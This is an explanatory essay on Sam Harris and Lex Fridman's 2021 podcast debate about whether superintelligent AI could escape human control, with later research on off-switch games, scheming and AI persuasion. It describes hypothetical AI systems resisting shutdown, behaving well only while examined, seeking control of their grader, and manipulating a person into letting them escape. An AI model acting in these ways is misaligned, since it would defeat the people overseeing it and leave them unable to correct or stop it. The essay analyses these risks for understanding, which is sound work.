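# Sam Harris and Lex Fridman on superintelligence and loss of control

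## The 2021 conversation and what the two men agreed on

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms people at every mental task that matters for gaining knowledge or power. In May 2021 the writer Sam Harris and the AI researcher Lex Fridman argued on Fridman's podcast about whether people could keep such a machine under control. Harris thought that machines more intelligent than people could well escape control. Fridman expected AI to become powerful gradually, among people and under their supervision, and thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Both spoke in ordinary language and answered each other directly, so it is fairly easy to see where they agree and disagree.

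### The speakers

Harris came to AI from outside the field. He studied philosophy at Stanford and took a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to Huberman Lab's *Dr. Sam Harris*, and he is best known for books on religion, free will and meditation. He had been warning about AI in public since *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk he gave at TEDSummit in June 2016. He told that audience that his scenario was "both terrifying and likely to occur", but that most of them would find it rather cool. Davey (2016) reported in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, an account for the Future of Life Institute, that Harris compared the danger to the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but still harm when the ants get in the way. He was not predicting armies of malicious robots.

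Fridman is an engineer. On his MIT page, *Lex Fridman*, he describes himself as a research scientist there since 2015, working on human-AI interaction, robotics and machine learning. Much of his work concerns cars. He helped collect data on how drivers behave when software does part of the driving, and he studied what drivers' glances reveal. In 2018 he lectured on "human-centered autonomous vehicles" at Drexel University, where he had earned all three of his degrees. Drexel's *Alum Lex Fridman Visits From MIT To Lead Public "AI" Lecture* announced the event.

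In "Arguing Machines", Fridman and his colleagues built a framework for human supervision of AI systems whose inner workings are opaque and whose decisions can kill people. They tried it on image classification and on data from Tesla's assisted steering. It is not surprising that, with this background, Fridman pictures advanced AI as something people supervise while it works. But a driver can judge the road about as well as the car can, and nobody could judge a situation as well as a superintelligence.

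### The episode and its transcript

The conversation, Fridman's *Sam Harris* (2021), came out on 20 May 2021 as episode 185 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* and lasts three hours and 23 minutes. According to the timestamps on the podcast's page for the episode, the AI segment runs from 2:16:27 to 2:37:10, about a tenth of the conversation, while the discussion of free will takes nearly an hour.

AI also comes up in passing in the early segment on consciousness, when Fridman asks what consciousness is and adds that he would like to know so that engineers can build it. Harris worries that people may build machines that pass the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can hold a conversation as a person would) and that seem conscious because their makers designed them to. Nobody would know whether these machines experienced anything. Such a machine might tell its owners that switching it off would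 be murder, and Harris expects that they would believe it. He is making a point about ethics, but he also describes a way of losing control of a machine, because people would be unwilling to switch it off even though they could.

The subject comes up again in the segment on free will, when Fridman teases Harris for talking negatively about robots. Harris replies that he looks forward to certain kinds of robots, and that "if we can get this right, this would be amazing." But he worries that machines might really suffer. He says that anyone who created a simulated hell and filled it with conscious minds would be worse than any mass murderer, even if they didn't know the minds were conscious. Fridman, who grew up in the Soviet Union, jokes that this is how he can tell Harris is not Russian, and asks whether beauty doesn't come from suffering. They then drop the point. In the segment on love,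 which starts at 3:02:47, Fridman asks whether people will ever build robots that they can love and that will love them back.

The available transcript is machine-made. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy produced it for *Lexicap*, a collection of captions for Fridman's podcast, by running OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper over the audio. It contains errors (the particle called a quark appears as "a cork") and does not name the speakers, so readers have to infer who is talking. This is seldom hard in the AI segment, since the two men take different sides, but it is harder where they agree or interrupt each other. At the start of the love segment, for instance, one of them says that love is something we should want to build into powerful machines. The same speaker seems to go on to define love in reply to Fridman's question, which suggests that it is Harris. It is worth checking a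 line like that against the recording before relying on it.

### What the terms mean

A machine can be superintelligent in the sense that worries Harris without matching every human ability. In the transcript of *Sam Harris*, he allows that developers may leave some abilities out, but he expects them to pursue whatever people care about most, which certainly includes scientific insight, new technology and anything else that brings power. Superhuman skill in those areas is enough for his argument, even if the machine is bad at telling jokes.

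Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want or what is good for them. Harris notices that what people want can differ from what is good for them. He describes a machine that only ever tries to improve human lives by humans' own view of "better", but grants that it might detect things people had missed and give them reason to revise that view.

The two men also ask for different degrees of alignment. Harris talks about machines perfectly aligned with human wellbeing. Fridman doubts that perfect alignment exists and has in mind the looser kind that people have with one another, which leaves room for plenty of conflict. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about what the word means, but probably not all of it. Loose alignment works among people partly because no single person is vastly more capable than everyone else, whereas a superintelligence would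 be.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system. It can happen without a hostile machine or a dramatic event. Harris says the machine must always remain responsive to people telling it that this is not what they meant and asking it to stop. If it no longer responds, they have lost control of it, even if things are pleasant in the meantime.

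An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, usually because AI systems help to build better ones. Each generation is better at the research that produces the next, so each round of improvement can speed up the one after it. The term has no fixed timescale. Fridman speaks of decades, while Harris thinks of game-playing programs that surpassed every human player and every earlier program in less than a day.

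### Harris on COVID and the failure to agree

Just before the AI segment, at 2:08:59, the conversation turns to how civilisation might destroy itself. Harris had recently put out a podcast episode with the writer Rob Reid about engineered viruses, and Fridman asks him what he considers the biggest threat to human survival. Harris answers that it is people's inability to agree on what the threats are and how to respond to them, rather than a specific threat such as a virus or AI.

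Harris's example is COVID-19, which he calls "a truly terrifyingly failed dress rehearsal" for something far worse. By his figures, the disease had killed about three million people and was fatal in roughly one case in a hundred, which made it nearly as mild as a pandemic could be while still being worse than flu. He thinks a much deadlier one is probably inevitable, because travel now links the whole world and more people are getting the tools to engineer viruses. Yet after a year of public discussion, Americans could not agree on the basic facts. Some thought the disease was a hoax. Harris finds it even stranger that others accepted it was real but feared the vaccine more than the infection.

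Fridman asks whether people might agree more when the threat is larger, and Harris concedes that they might. If everybody could see an asteroid coming, he says, people might get off Twitter and build the rockets to divert it. But he points out that in the first weeks of the pandemic, when COVID looked most frightening, many Americans assumed it would not reach them, despite reports from Italy warning that hospitals elsewhere were about two weeks from the same collapse. When it reached New York, people in the middle of the country took it for a big-city problem. Harris is more pessimistic about slower dangers such as climate change, which he sees no prospect of solving by political persuasion. He puts his hope in products, such as electric cars, that people will buy for selfish reasons.

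COVID is good evidence that fear alone does not produce agreement, at least in one badly divided country, but weaker evidence that societies cannot cope with threats. Earlier in the same conversation, Harris marvels that he and Fridman can sit together because both have had an mRNA vaccine, and adds that a malaria vaccine seems to be on its way. So the technical response to COVID succeeded quickly, even while the public argument about it was going badly. Someone hopeful about AI could say that engineers may likewise solve the safety problem without waiting for everyone to agree that there is one.

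That reply is weaker for superintelligence, because a vaccine protects the people who take it even if their neighbours refuse. If a single developer loses control of a superintelligence, the care that other developers took may protect nobody, so agreement would matter much more than it did with COVID. Harris's remedy for climate change has a similar weakness, since it depends on buyers preferring the safe product. Fridman's later case for AI that develops among people also assumes that systems will have to convince people they are safe before people give them much responsibility. Buyers might just as easily prefer the more capable system and trust that it is safe.

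Fridman does not answer the point about agreement when Harris makes it. He says he has a number of positive things to say in response, but that Harris has opened too many threads. He then picks one, AI.

### What they agreed on

Fridman opens the AI segment by suggesting that Harris and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both think building AI amounts to summoning a demon. "Well, potentially," Harris answers. He then sets out the three assumptions behind his view and says any of them could be wrong, though he thinks the weight of the evidence favours them. This opening is more guarded than that of his TED talk five years earlier.

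When Harris has finished, Fridman says that he agrees with most of the initial points. He does not go through them individually, so the extent of his agreement has to be inferred. He does not object to the idea that silicon could support intelligence as well as a brain does, or that progress will continue until machines surpass human ability. Harris had used birds as an example of creatures at the mercy of plans they cannot understand, and Fridman accepts that people might one day be in that position relative to machines. He also believes that an intelligence explosion will happen, but says "there's a lot of explosion to be done" before humans are in the position of birds.

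Fridman also worries about nearer dangers. In the transcript he calls autonomous weapons highly concerning and says that the United States and China are both developing them. He is "personally terrified" by the use of machine learning to engineer viruses, even for research. He and Harris are very close on this last subject, since Harris had described the danger of engineered pandemics a few minutes earlier.

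Harris shares much of Fridman's optimism about what AI could do. He thinks robots would be amazing and that self-driving cars might cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to something like 400. He calls self-driving technology obviously good, but he sees small alignment problems even there, such as how a car should choose whom to hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

Harris and Fridman largely agree about which outcomes are possible but disagree about which are likely. Fridman grants that many trajectories would destroy human civilisation, and claims only that people will more likely take one that does not. Harris holds that living alongside something more intelligent than oneself is usually dangerous, and guesses that there are more ways to build such a machine badly than to build it well. Neither man gives a probability, so it is hard to tell from the 2021 conversation alone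 how far apart they were. Read literally, Fridman's claim would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand or 40 per cent. Most people would find the higher figure alarming, and Harris could accept it without giving up much of his case.

Two years later, both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fridman is listed among the AI scientists and Harris among the other notable figures. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (30 May 2023) noted that the statement was only 22 words long, shorter than an earlier open letter that had demanded a six-month halt to the development of more advanced systems. The statement does not call for a halt or give a probability of extinction, so a person who thinks extinction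 is unlikely can sign it in good conscience, provided he does not think the risk is small enough to ignore.

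## Harris's case that superintelligence could escape control

In their 2021 conversation, Harris told Fridman that his case rests on three "parsimonious" assumptions. The first two, which concern whether superhuman machines will arrive, are that silicon can do whatever a brain does to be intelligent and that progress in AI will not stop. The third is that some ways of building such machines would prevent people from living happily alongside them. He adds what he calls a rider, a guess that there are more bad ways to build them than good ones.

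### Reaching superhuman machines

Substrate independence is the claim that intelligence depends on how a system processes information, not on what the system is made of. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Harris says that there is nothing magical about "having a computer made of meat". He thinks anyone building intelligent machines must believe this. That is probably true, but it isn't evidence, since people who tried to build perpetual-motion machines believed in those too. An earlier point in the conversation is closer to evidence. He argues that language must be a matter of information processing because disrupting the right brain circuits disrupts speech. This shows that language depends on what neurons do, not that anything else could do the same. But chatbots now hold fluent conversations on silicon, so the assumption looks safe, at least for language.

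Harris is much less sure about consciousness, describing himself as in "coin toss mode" over whether it arises from information processing or is a basic feature of matter. This uncertainty doesn't weaken his case about control, because a machine without consciousness could still outwit people.

The second assumption requires only that progress continue, even if it is slower than Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Harris had made a similar point in his 2016 TED talk, where he argued that being told superintelligence is fifty years away is no comfort, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

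This argument has a small gap, because progress can continue forever without passing a given point. Suppose a system starts at 50 per cent of human ability and gains 20 points, then 10, then 5, and so on. It keeps improving but never gets past 90 per cent. So Harris also needs to assume that there is no ceiling at or below the human level. He said so in 2016, when his third and last assumption was that people are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. In 2021 his third assumption was instead the claim about badly built machines, and he filled the gap with an example about calculators.

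Harris calls human-level AI a mirage. He says his phone is already a superhuman calculator, and nobody building a machine with human-level intelligence would make it only as good at arithmetic as he is. Unless its makers decided to "dumb it down", a machine that could do everything a person can do would calculate, remember and search far better than any person from its first day. People would therefore never live with machines that were merely their equals.

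The example is a good argument against the idea that AI will settle at the human level, but it doesn't show that the change will be quick. Pocket calculators were superhuman for decades without threatening anybody, because they could only do arithmetic. Machines gain abilities unevenly, and a long time could pass between the first superhuman skill and the last one that matters for power. Harris argues separately that machines could master the later skills as suddenly as the program AlphaZero mastered chess.

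### Off switches and birds

Harris rejects the common reply that people could simply turn the machine off or keep it as a servant forever. He calls these ideas "cartoon pictures" and a failure to imagine "what is actually entailed by greater intelligence". He says the machine would be autonomous in all kinds of ways, because it had to be in order to become more intelligent than its makers, and it could foresee that they might try to turn it off. He concludes that people must never end up negotiating with such a machine, and must build it from the start to keep accepting correction.

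Harris moves rather quickly from intelligence to power. He treats "more intelligent" as meaning "more competent", but a brilliant prisoner may still be unable to escape. To stop people from switching it off, a machine would need a way to act on the world, such as money, access to other computers, or people willing to help it. It would also need a reason to resist. Harris doesn't give one in 2021, but Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, did so as a guest on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, in September 2025. "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," Soares said. Even a machine with no fear of death would have a reason to resist its owners, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the machine off first.

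People build AI systems to do useful things, and a system isolated from the world would be safer but would earn its owners much less. The owners therefore have a reason to give it the access that would make the off switch unreliable. Harris's argument does not require the system to escape isolation by itself if its owners are likely to give it that access.

Harris uses a comparison with birds to describe what could happen after people lose control. If birds could think about their position, he says, they would see that people might at any time discover something they care about more than birds. People sometimes pay attention to birds, sometimes lose interest, and sometimes kill them all "for reasons they can't possibly understand". As with the ants in his TED talk, none of this requires hatred. People may leave a forest alone for a century and then clear it to build a road. The comparison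 shows that past good treatment is a poor guarantee of future safety when it depends on the interests of a stronger party whose plans the weaker one cannot understand.

Birds did not design people, however, whereas developers have a good deal of influence over an AI system's aims before it becomes powerful. Harris would presumably answer that this influence has to last. He says "perpetually" more than once, and worries that machines whose "horizons of value and cognition" exceed human ones might one day decide that people should disappear. He also says that these wider horizons follow "by definition" from greater intelligence, but that does not follow. Greater intelligence means a better ability to work things out. It may or may not bring new values, and a machine might get steadily better at pursuing the aims it started with. That would be very good or very bad, depending on whether its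 makers got those aims right.

### From possible to likely

Harris's third assumption is that there "have to be ways" of building superhuman machines that are not aligned with a happy coexistence. This is hard to deny because it means only that a bad outcome is possible. There are also ways of building bridges that collapse, and most people still cross bridges without worrying. To show that a bad outcome is likely, Harris needs the rider to this assumption, which he offers only as a guess.

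Harris adds that there are more ways to build the machines badly than to build them "perfectly". As worded, this is true but not very informative, because almost any task has more imperfect solutions than perfect ones. It would help more to know how many of the imperfect solutions are tolerable and which solutions developers are likely to reach.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the second of these points in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), though they were answering a narrower argument than Harris's. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Some researchers had argued that a trained system is likely to be a schemer because so many different goals would give it a reason to scheme. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. A network that has learned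 to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new photographs in 2^20 ways, or a little over a million, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked at random among all the patterns that fit the old photographs, the network would almost certainly fail on the new ones. In practice networks do well on new examples, so training strongly favors some patterns over others, and counting the bad possibilities does not show how likely it is to produce one.

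Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs a network might learn, giving more weight to simple ones because training tends to find them. The argument then no longer implies that networks will fail on new photographs. Whether it still implies scheming depends on how simple a scheming program is compared with an honest one, which nobody has settled.

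The risk also depends on how well developers understand what they are making. Engineers can build bridges that stand up because they know what each part does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appeared on Making Sense with Soares, said that building an AI is "a little bit more like growing an organism", since nobody writes each line knowing what it means. Developers can test how the result behaves, but a system that shares their goals may behave just like one that has only learned to pass the tests, until the stakes change. If so, which one they get will depend on what the training process tends to produce, and their intentions will have less influence on the result than an engineer's have on a bridge.

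There is some reason to worry about those preferences. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a system tries things and receives a score. A system that learns to work out what the grader will score highly can use that skill on every task, instead of learning a separate trick for each. The skill becomes more useful as the tasks become more varied, so varied training may favour systems that seek reward.

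This argument follows Belrose and Pope in starting from what training favours rather than from how many bad designs exist. But it gives Harris a better reason for his worry than the rider does, because what a grader rewards can differ from what is good for people. It still falls well short of establishing his conclusion. Reward-seeking systems may behave well wherever the scoring is good, and real helpfulness might also be a strategy that works across many tasks. A system that seeks high scores doesn't necessarily plan to escape, although a capable enough one might notice that controlling the grader is the surest way to get them.

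Harris could also base his case on the number of systems built. Suppose each new superhuman system had only a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, and that the chances were independent. After 100 systems, the chance that at least one had escaped would be about 63 per cent. The real chances would not be independent, because developers would learn from near misses, well-behaved systems might help to contain the others, and a shared mistake could affect many systems at once. Still, the calculation shows why Harris can worry about whether machines will remain safe "perpetually" without believing that most designs are bad.

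### Russell's plan and the off-switch game

Harris does mention one possible solution in 2021, a machine that only ever tries to improve people's lives as they themselves would judge it. He calls this the "cartoon plan" of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. This short version leaves out most of what makes the plan interesting. In Russell's model, known as an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it is unsure about and has to learn. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

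Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it to a human and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine's only objective is a good result for the human, but it is uncertain whether the human would like the action.

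Suppose the machine assigns a 0.7 probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The machine therefore does better by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, and the gain of 3 over acting at once comes entirely from the bad cases that the human prevents.

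The gain shrinks if the machine becomes more certain or the human makes mistakes. In the table below, a human with a 20 per cent error rate stops one good action in five and lets through one bad action in five.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 70% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
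| 70% | 30% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 2% | 9.8 | 9.7 | −0.1 |

With these payoffs, the machine gains by waiting only if the human is less likely than the machine to be wrong. In the last row, the human is right 98 times out of 100, but the machine still does better by going ahead without asking.

This makes it harder to rely on the model to keep a superintelligence under control, because such a machine would expect to be right more often than people about most things. Russell hopes it would stay unsure about what people want, even when it knew far more than they did about everything else. People are the best source of evidence about what they want, and their wishes change, so some uncertainty might well remain. But the 99 per cent in the table is the machine's own estimate. If it has learned the wrong idea of what people want and is confident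 in it, it will ignore the switch when people most need to use it.

The game also assumes that the machine cares only about the human's payoff. A machine with a different goal would gain nothing from the human's judgement, and the off switch would only be an obstacle to it. So the model describes how a well-designed machine would behave, but not how to build one. Soares said on Making Sense that nobody is anywhere near being able to give AI systems a chosen goal that they would keep after becoming superintelligent. If he is right, Russell's plan has the same difficulty as every other plan, because developers would first have to make the machine care about human preferences.

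### The second appearance, in 2023

Harris returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2023 for episode 365, about four months after ChatGPT came out. According to the outline on the podcast's page, they discussed AI for about 16 minutes, from 3:29:45 to 3:45:48, after long segments on Donald Trump, Twitter and COVID. A machine-generated summary of the episode paraphrases what Harris said about AI but leaves out Fridman's replies.

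By that account, Harris still thought that a machine more competent than people, with aims that had drifted from theirs, might treat them as people treat insects. ChatGPT impressed him, but he doubted that its methods would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. He expected people to develop AGI eventually anyway, partly because there was so much money to be made from it.

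Harris's doubt about the methods does little to weaken his 2021 argument, which never depended on a particular technique. The point about money strengthens the argument because it gives a reason to expect continued progress, which he had earlier just assumed. He also worried about language models spreading falsehoods, a danger that doesn't require superintelligence.

He had been discussing these subjects a week earlier in Making Sense's *The Trouble with AI* (2023), with Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as guests. They covered the limits of current methods, a possible flood of misinformation, and the idea of building uncertainty about human values into AGI. Harris may have taken some of his caution about ChatGPT from that conversation, since Marcus is a well-known critic of the methods behind it. In August of the same year the interviewer Steven Bartlett asked him whether he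 had become optimistic since his TED talk. "I can't say I'm optimistic," he answered in The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*

Harris does not appear to have returned to Fridman's podcast, so his later views have to come from other sources, mostly his own show.

### What Harris has kept and changed

Harris still has the same basic worry about control. In *Can We Survive AI?*, a 2025 episode of Making Sense, he interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The subjects included deception by language models and whether AI systems might develop survival instincts. Yudkowsky and Soares believe superintelligence would necessarily end humanity, which goes well beyond anything Harris claimed in 2021. His third assumption was only that some ways of building it would go badly, and interviewing them does not commit him to their view.

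Harris has become more willing to talk about odds. In one episode of Making Sense, he says that the people who build and fund AI are "telling us we're in coin-toss land". He attributes this estimate to them and does not say it is his own. Unlike the argument he gave Fridman, which rests on assumptions that anybody can examine, this one rests on what insiders believe. Insiders know the systems best, but they have never seen a superintelligence, and some may gain from making their products sound powerful.

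Sam Harris's interests have widened from AI itself to the politics around it. In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, an April 2026 episode of Making Sense, he and the technology ethicist Tristan Harris discussed the race between AI companies and the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. They also discussed the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments may stop caring about their citizens once wealth comes from AI rather than from people's work. The episode includes a parallel with *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, and its effect on public opinion. A February 2026 episode had already discussed the "looming end of white-collar work".

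Some of these problems would remain even if engineers solved alignment. Discussing universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, Harris complains on Making Sense that people cannot agree what to do even "under conditions of perfect success". That disagreement could spoil the success. He had said much the same about COVID in 2021, when the failure to agree made a disaster more likely.

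Harris still discusses loss of control on his podcast. Podurama's episode list for *Making Sense with Sam Harris* includes a September 2026 episode, "A Coin Toss for the Future", in which he and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discuss misalignment and the risk of losing control. In October he talked to the journalist Kevin Roose about the race to build AGI.

Harris's position has changed most clearly on timing. The argument he gave Fridman doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. But in a Making Sense episode introducing a podcast series on AI, he says that people have "something like a tightrope walk to perform successfully now", in this generation and "Not a hundred years from now". If that forecast turned out to be wrong, it wouldn't undermine his three assumptions, but he would have a weaker case for putting AI ahead of more immediate dangers.

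## Fridman's case for AI that grows up among people

Fridman agrees with Harris that people could one day be at the mercy of machines, but he doubts that a machine could gain that much power without human cooperation. He argues that AI must become part of human society to become powerful, and that it must be aligned to become part of society. If he is right, most of the dangerous designs Harris imagines will fail while they are still fairly weak.

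### The funnel of society

Fridman says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI will have to "go through the funnel of society" before it becomes superintelligent. Harris asks whether he means connecting brains to computers, so that people become "the brainstem to the robot overlords". Fridman says that could happen too, but he has something more ordinary in mind. He expects AI systems to work next to people, who will give the systems more to do as they come to trust them.

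Fridman takes his example from the military, although autonomous weapons worry him. He expects the officers who now make strategic decisions to work alongside a machine, and to be convinced that it is "safer than humans", before an army lets it make those decisions. He also expects its developers to add safety switches as its responsibilities grow. This is fairly plausible, because a commander has little use for a weapon that ignores orders. But "safe" may only mean safe for the commander's own side, and an army that expects its enemy to deploy such a weapon first may settle for weaker evidence of safety.

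Fridman doesn't explain why a very capable system couldn't bypass the funnel. He could point out that a system in development needs chips, electricity, data and money, all of which people control. A company whose AI behaves erratically will lose customers and then struggle to pay for a more powerful version.

This is a reply to Harris's guess that there are more bad ways to build superhuman machines than good ones. Society tests and selects designs rather than picking them at random. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 possible designs are bad, and that testers and customers reject 99 per cent of the bad designs and 10 per cent of the good ones. Nine bad designs and 90 good ones remain, so the bad share falls from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. A second round of checks, equally strict and independent of the first, would cut it to about 0.1 per cent. Accumulated safeguards like these could make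 a dangerous system very unlikely even if most possible designs were bad.

The second round helps so much only because its mistakes are independent of the first round's. If the nine bad designs got through because they behave well whenever people are watching, they will get through every later round for the same reason. The funnel should work well against visibly unreliable systems, but it gives much less protection against a system that has learned what its examiners want to see.

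Fridman is mostly thinking of visible failures. He doubts that self-driving cars will suddenly start murdering pedestrians so that nobody is left to die on the road. That seems right, because a car that followed its instructions so literally would presumably make smaller mistakes of the same kind first, and engineers would notice them.

### Imperfect alignment

Fridman expects AI to be aligned with people only as loosely as people are with one another. He pictures machines joining "the game theoretic dance of human society", in which the result of each choice depends on what others choose. A landlord and a tenant, for example, want different things, but both usually do better by keeping their agreement than by breaking it. On this view, a machine need not share every human value, as long as cooperating with people serves its goals better than fighting them.

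Such cooperation benefits the machine only while people have something to offer it or some way to stop it, and Fridman thinks they will have something to offer for a long time. He says that human beings are intelligent "in ways we don't understand", and that common sense, reasoning about the world and consciousness all involve work that people don't notice themselves doing. He says a machine can master chess alone because the game is detached from human society. If he is right about the hidden work, machines will still need human partners long after they outperform people at many separate tasks. But this only postpones the problem, because cooperation would give people little protection once they were to the machines as birds are to people.

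### "Not always"

Fridman says there will always be "closed loop supervision" before AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that people will watch what a system does and correct it as it goes. He immediately changes "always" to "much more likely". The correction matters because a single unsupervised system might be enough for a disaster. His claim also covers only the period before superintelligence, whereas Harris worries mainly about what happens afterwards.

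Fridman's research gives an idea of what he means by supervision. In "Arguing Machines", a second AI system checks the first, and a human steps in when the two disagree. The human doesn't have to watch every decision, which makes the method practical for a car or an image classifier. The method fails if both systems make the same mistake, because the human gets no warning.

Supervision also depends on who the supervisors are. Fridman wonders how many "dumb" or "evil" people there are, and says that smart and kind people outnumber them. He calls this his theory, then his hope, then his sense, so he doesn't seem very sure of it. Even if he is right, the smart and kind majority helps only if it can stop the others.

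Harris replies that people who are smart and otherwise good but reckless are also a worry. He mentions the first nuclear test, when some scientists were still checking their calculations, and later tests whose yields differed significantly from predictions. He also describes James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA, in which Watson seems preoccupied with beating his rival Linus Pauling. These examples serve Harris's argument better than a villain would, because such people would pass most tests of character and are the sort society trusts with powerful technology.

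### Robots that people could love

Fridman hopes for more than useful, obedient machines, and thinks AI might enter society as a friend as well as a colleague. In his introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Kate Darling*, a pre-pandemic interview with a researcher who studies social robots, he called the emotional connection between people and lifelike machines one of the most exciting topics in AI. Two months after his conversation with Harris, he was a guest on Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman*, where he described his dream of robots that guide people to be the best versions of themselves. That episode, which the show later shortened for its *Essentials*, also covers loneliness, manipulation and the rights of robots.

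Fridman and Harris mean somewhat different things by love. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Harris describes it as a deep commitment to another person's wellbeing, so that their happiness becomes part of one's own. Fridman compares love to penguins huddling together in a cold wind. He says people escape the cruelty of life for a while by sharing an illusion, "the magic of human connection". A robot that only seemed to care could not love anyone in Harris's sense, but it might still provide some of the warmth Fridman has in mind.

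Fridman asks whether people will ever build robots that they can love and that will love them back. Harris expects "irresistibly lovable robots that seem to love us". Fridman questions the word "seem" and asks whether love isn't an illusion anyway. Harris answers with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a humanoid robot charms a young man into helping her escape from a locked research facility and then abandons him there. Harris says the robot "certainly seemed to love him until she got out of the box".

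Harris doubts that anyone could tell from the outside whether such a robot felt anything. Nobody can prove that other people are conscious either, but he thinks it is reasonable to believe they are, because their brains are like one's own and evolved in the same way. For similar reasons, he would not deny consciousness to apes and other mammals. This reasoning would not apply to a robot, however conscious it seemed.

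Fridman suggests that consciousness might come from knowing that one will die, or might be a kind of social tool. He isn't sure he believes this, but part of him hopes it's true, because it would make consciousness easier to engineer. Harris replies that babies respond to other people as people before they have language, and that meditation and psychedelic drugs can leave someone fully conscious without using words. To Harris, consciousness is only the fact that "the lights are on", and it requires neither a concept of death nor a sense of self.

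### Is manipulation like chess?

Harris expects machines to outmatch people at deception as they already do at chess. He imagines robots that, by 2070 or so, are more intelligent than people and can display any emotion perfectly. The former world champion Garry Kasparov will not "get lucky next week" against the best chess program, and Harris thinks people would do no better against a machine trying to manipulate them.

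Fridman answers that he doesn't know "if love is like chess". He points out that most people don't play against AlphaZero and still prefer human opponents. Harris says he was talking about manipulation, not about whom people prefer to play. Harris is asking what a machine could do to someone in a relationship with it, while Fridman is asking whether people would choose the relationship. There is now some evidence on both questions.

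In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their support for a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points compared with a neutral conversation. The debaters' effect was 6 points smaller, and no individual persuader did better than the AI.

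In a third experiment, professional canvassers also trailed the AI by about 6 points. In the fourth, they tried to raise money for Save the Children, for which their firm had collected donations for years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for the AI.

So machines already out-persuade skilled people in text, decades before Harris's imagined date. The AI usually replied in under a second and wrote nearly 300 words at a time, about five times as many as the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' speed and message length, debaters who had practised with a coaching tool matched it. Chess is different, because a top program would still beat Kasparov if it had to take as long over each move as he did. The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come largely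 from the number of factual claims it makes in a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

Harris's comparison also conflates two things. The experiments show that AI outperforms other persuaders, but Harris is worried about AI beating the person it is talking to. An average shift of 14 points out of 100 is large for a short conversation, but it leaves most people far from total surrender. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

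*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The experiments mostly measured persuasion, but one result comes closer to Harris's fear. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones.

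Hidden persuasion had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

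This supports Fridman's side of the exchange. People can avoid losing to a chess program by not playing it, and a chatbot that has to wait for its subject to come up may get few chances to argue. But a machine trying to escape control could concentrate on whoever had the right access and was easiest to persuade, and an average over thousands of people reveals little about that person. The robot in *Ex Machina*, for example, needed only one man who could open a door. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world, but still takes seriously the possibility that an AI could get people to act on its behalf before it could act alone.

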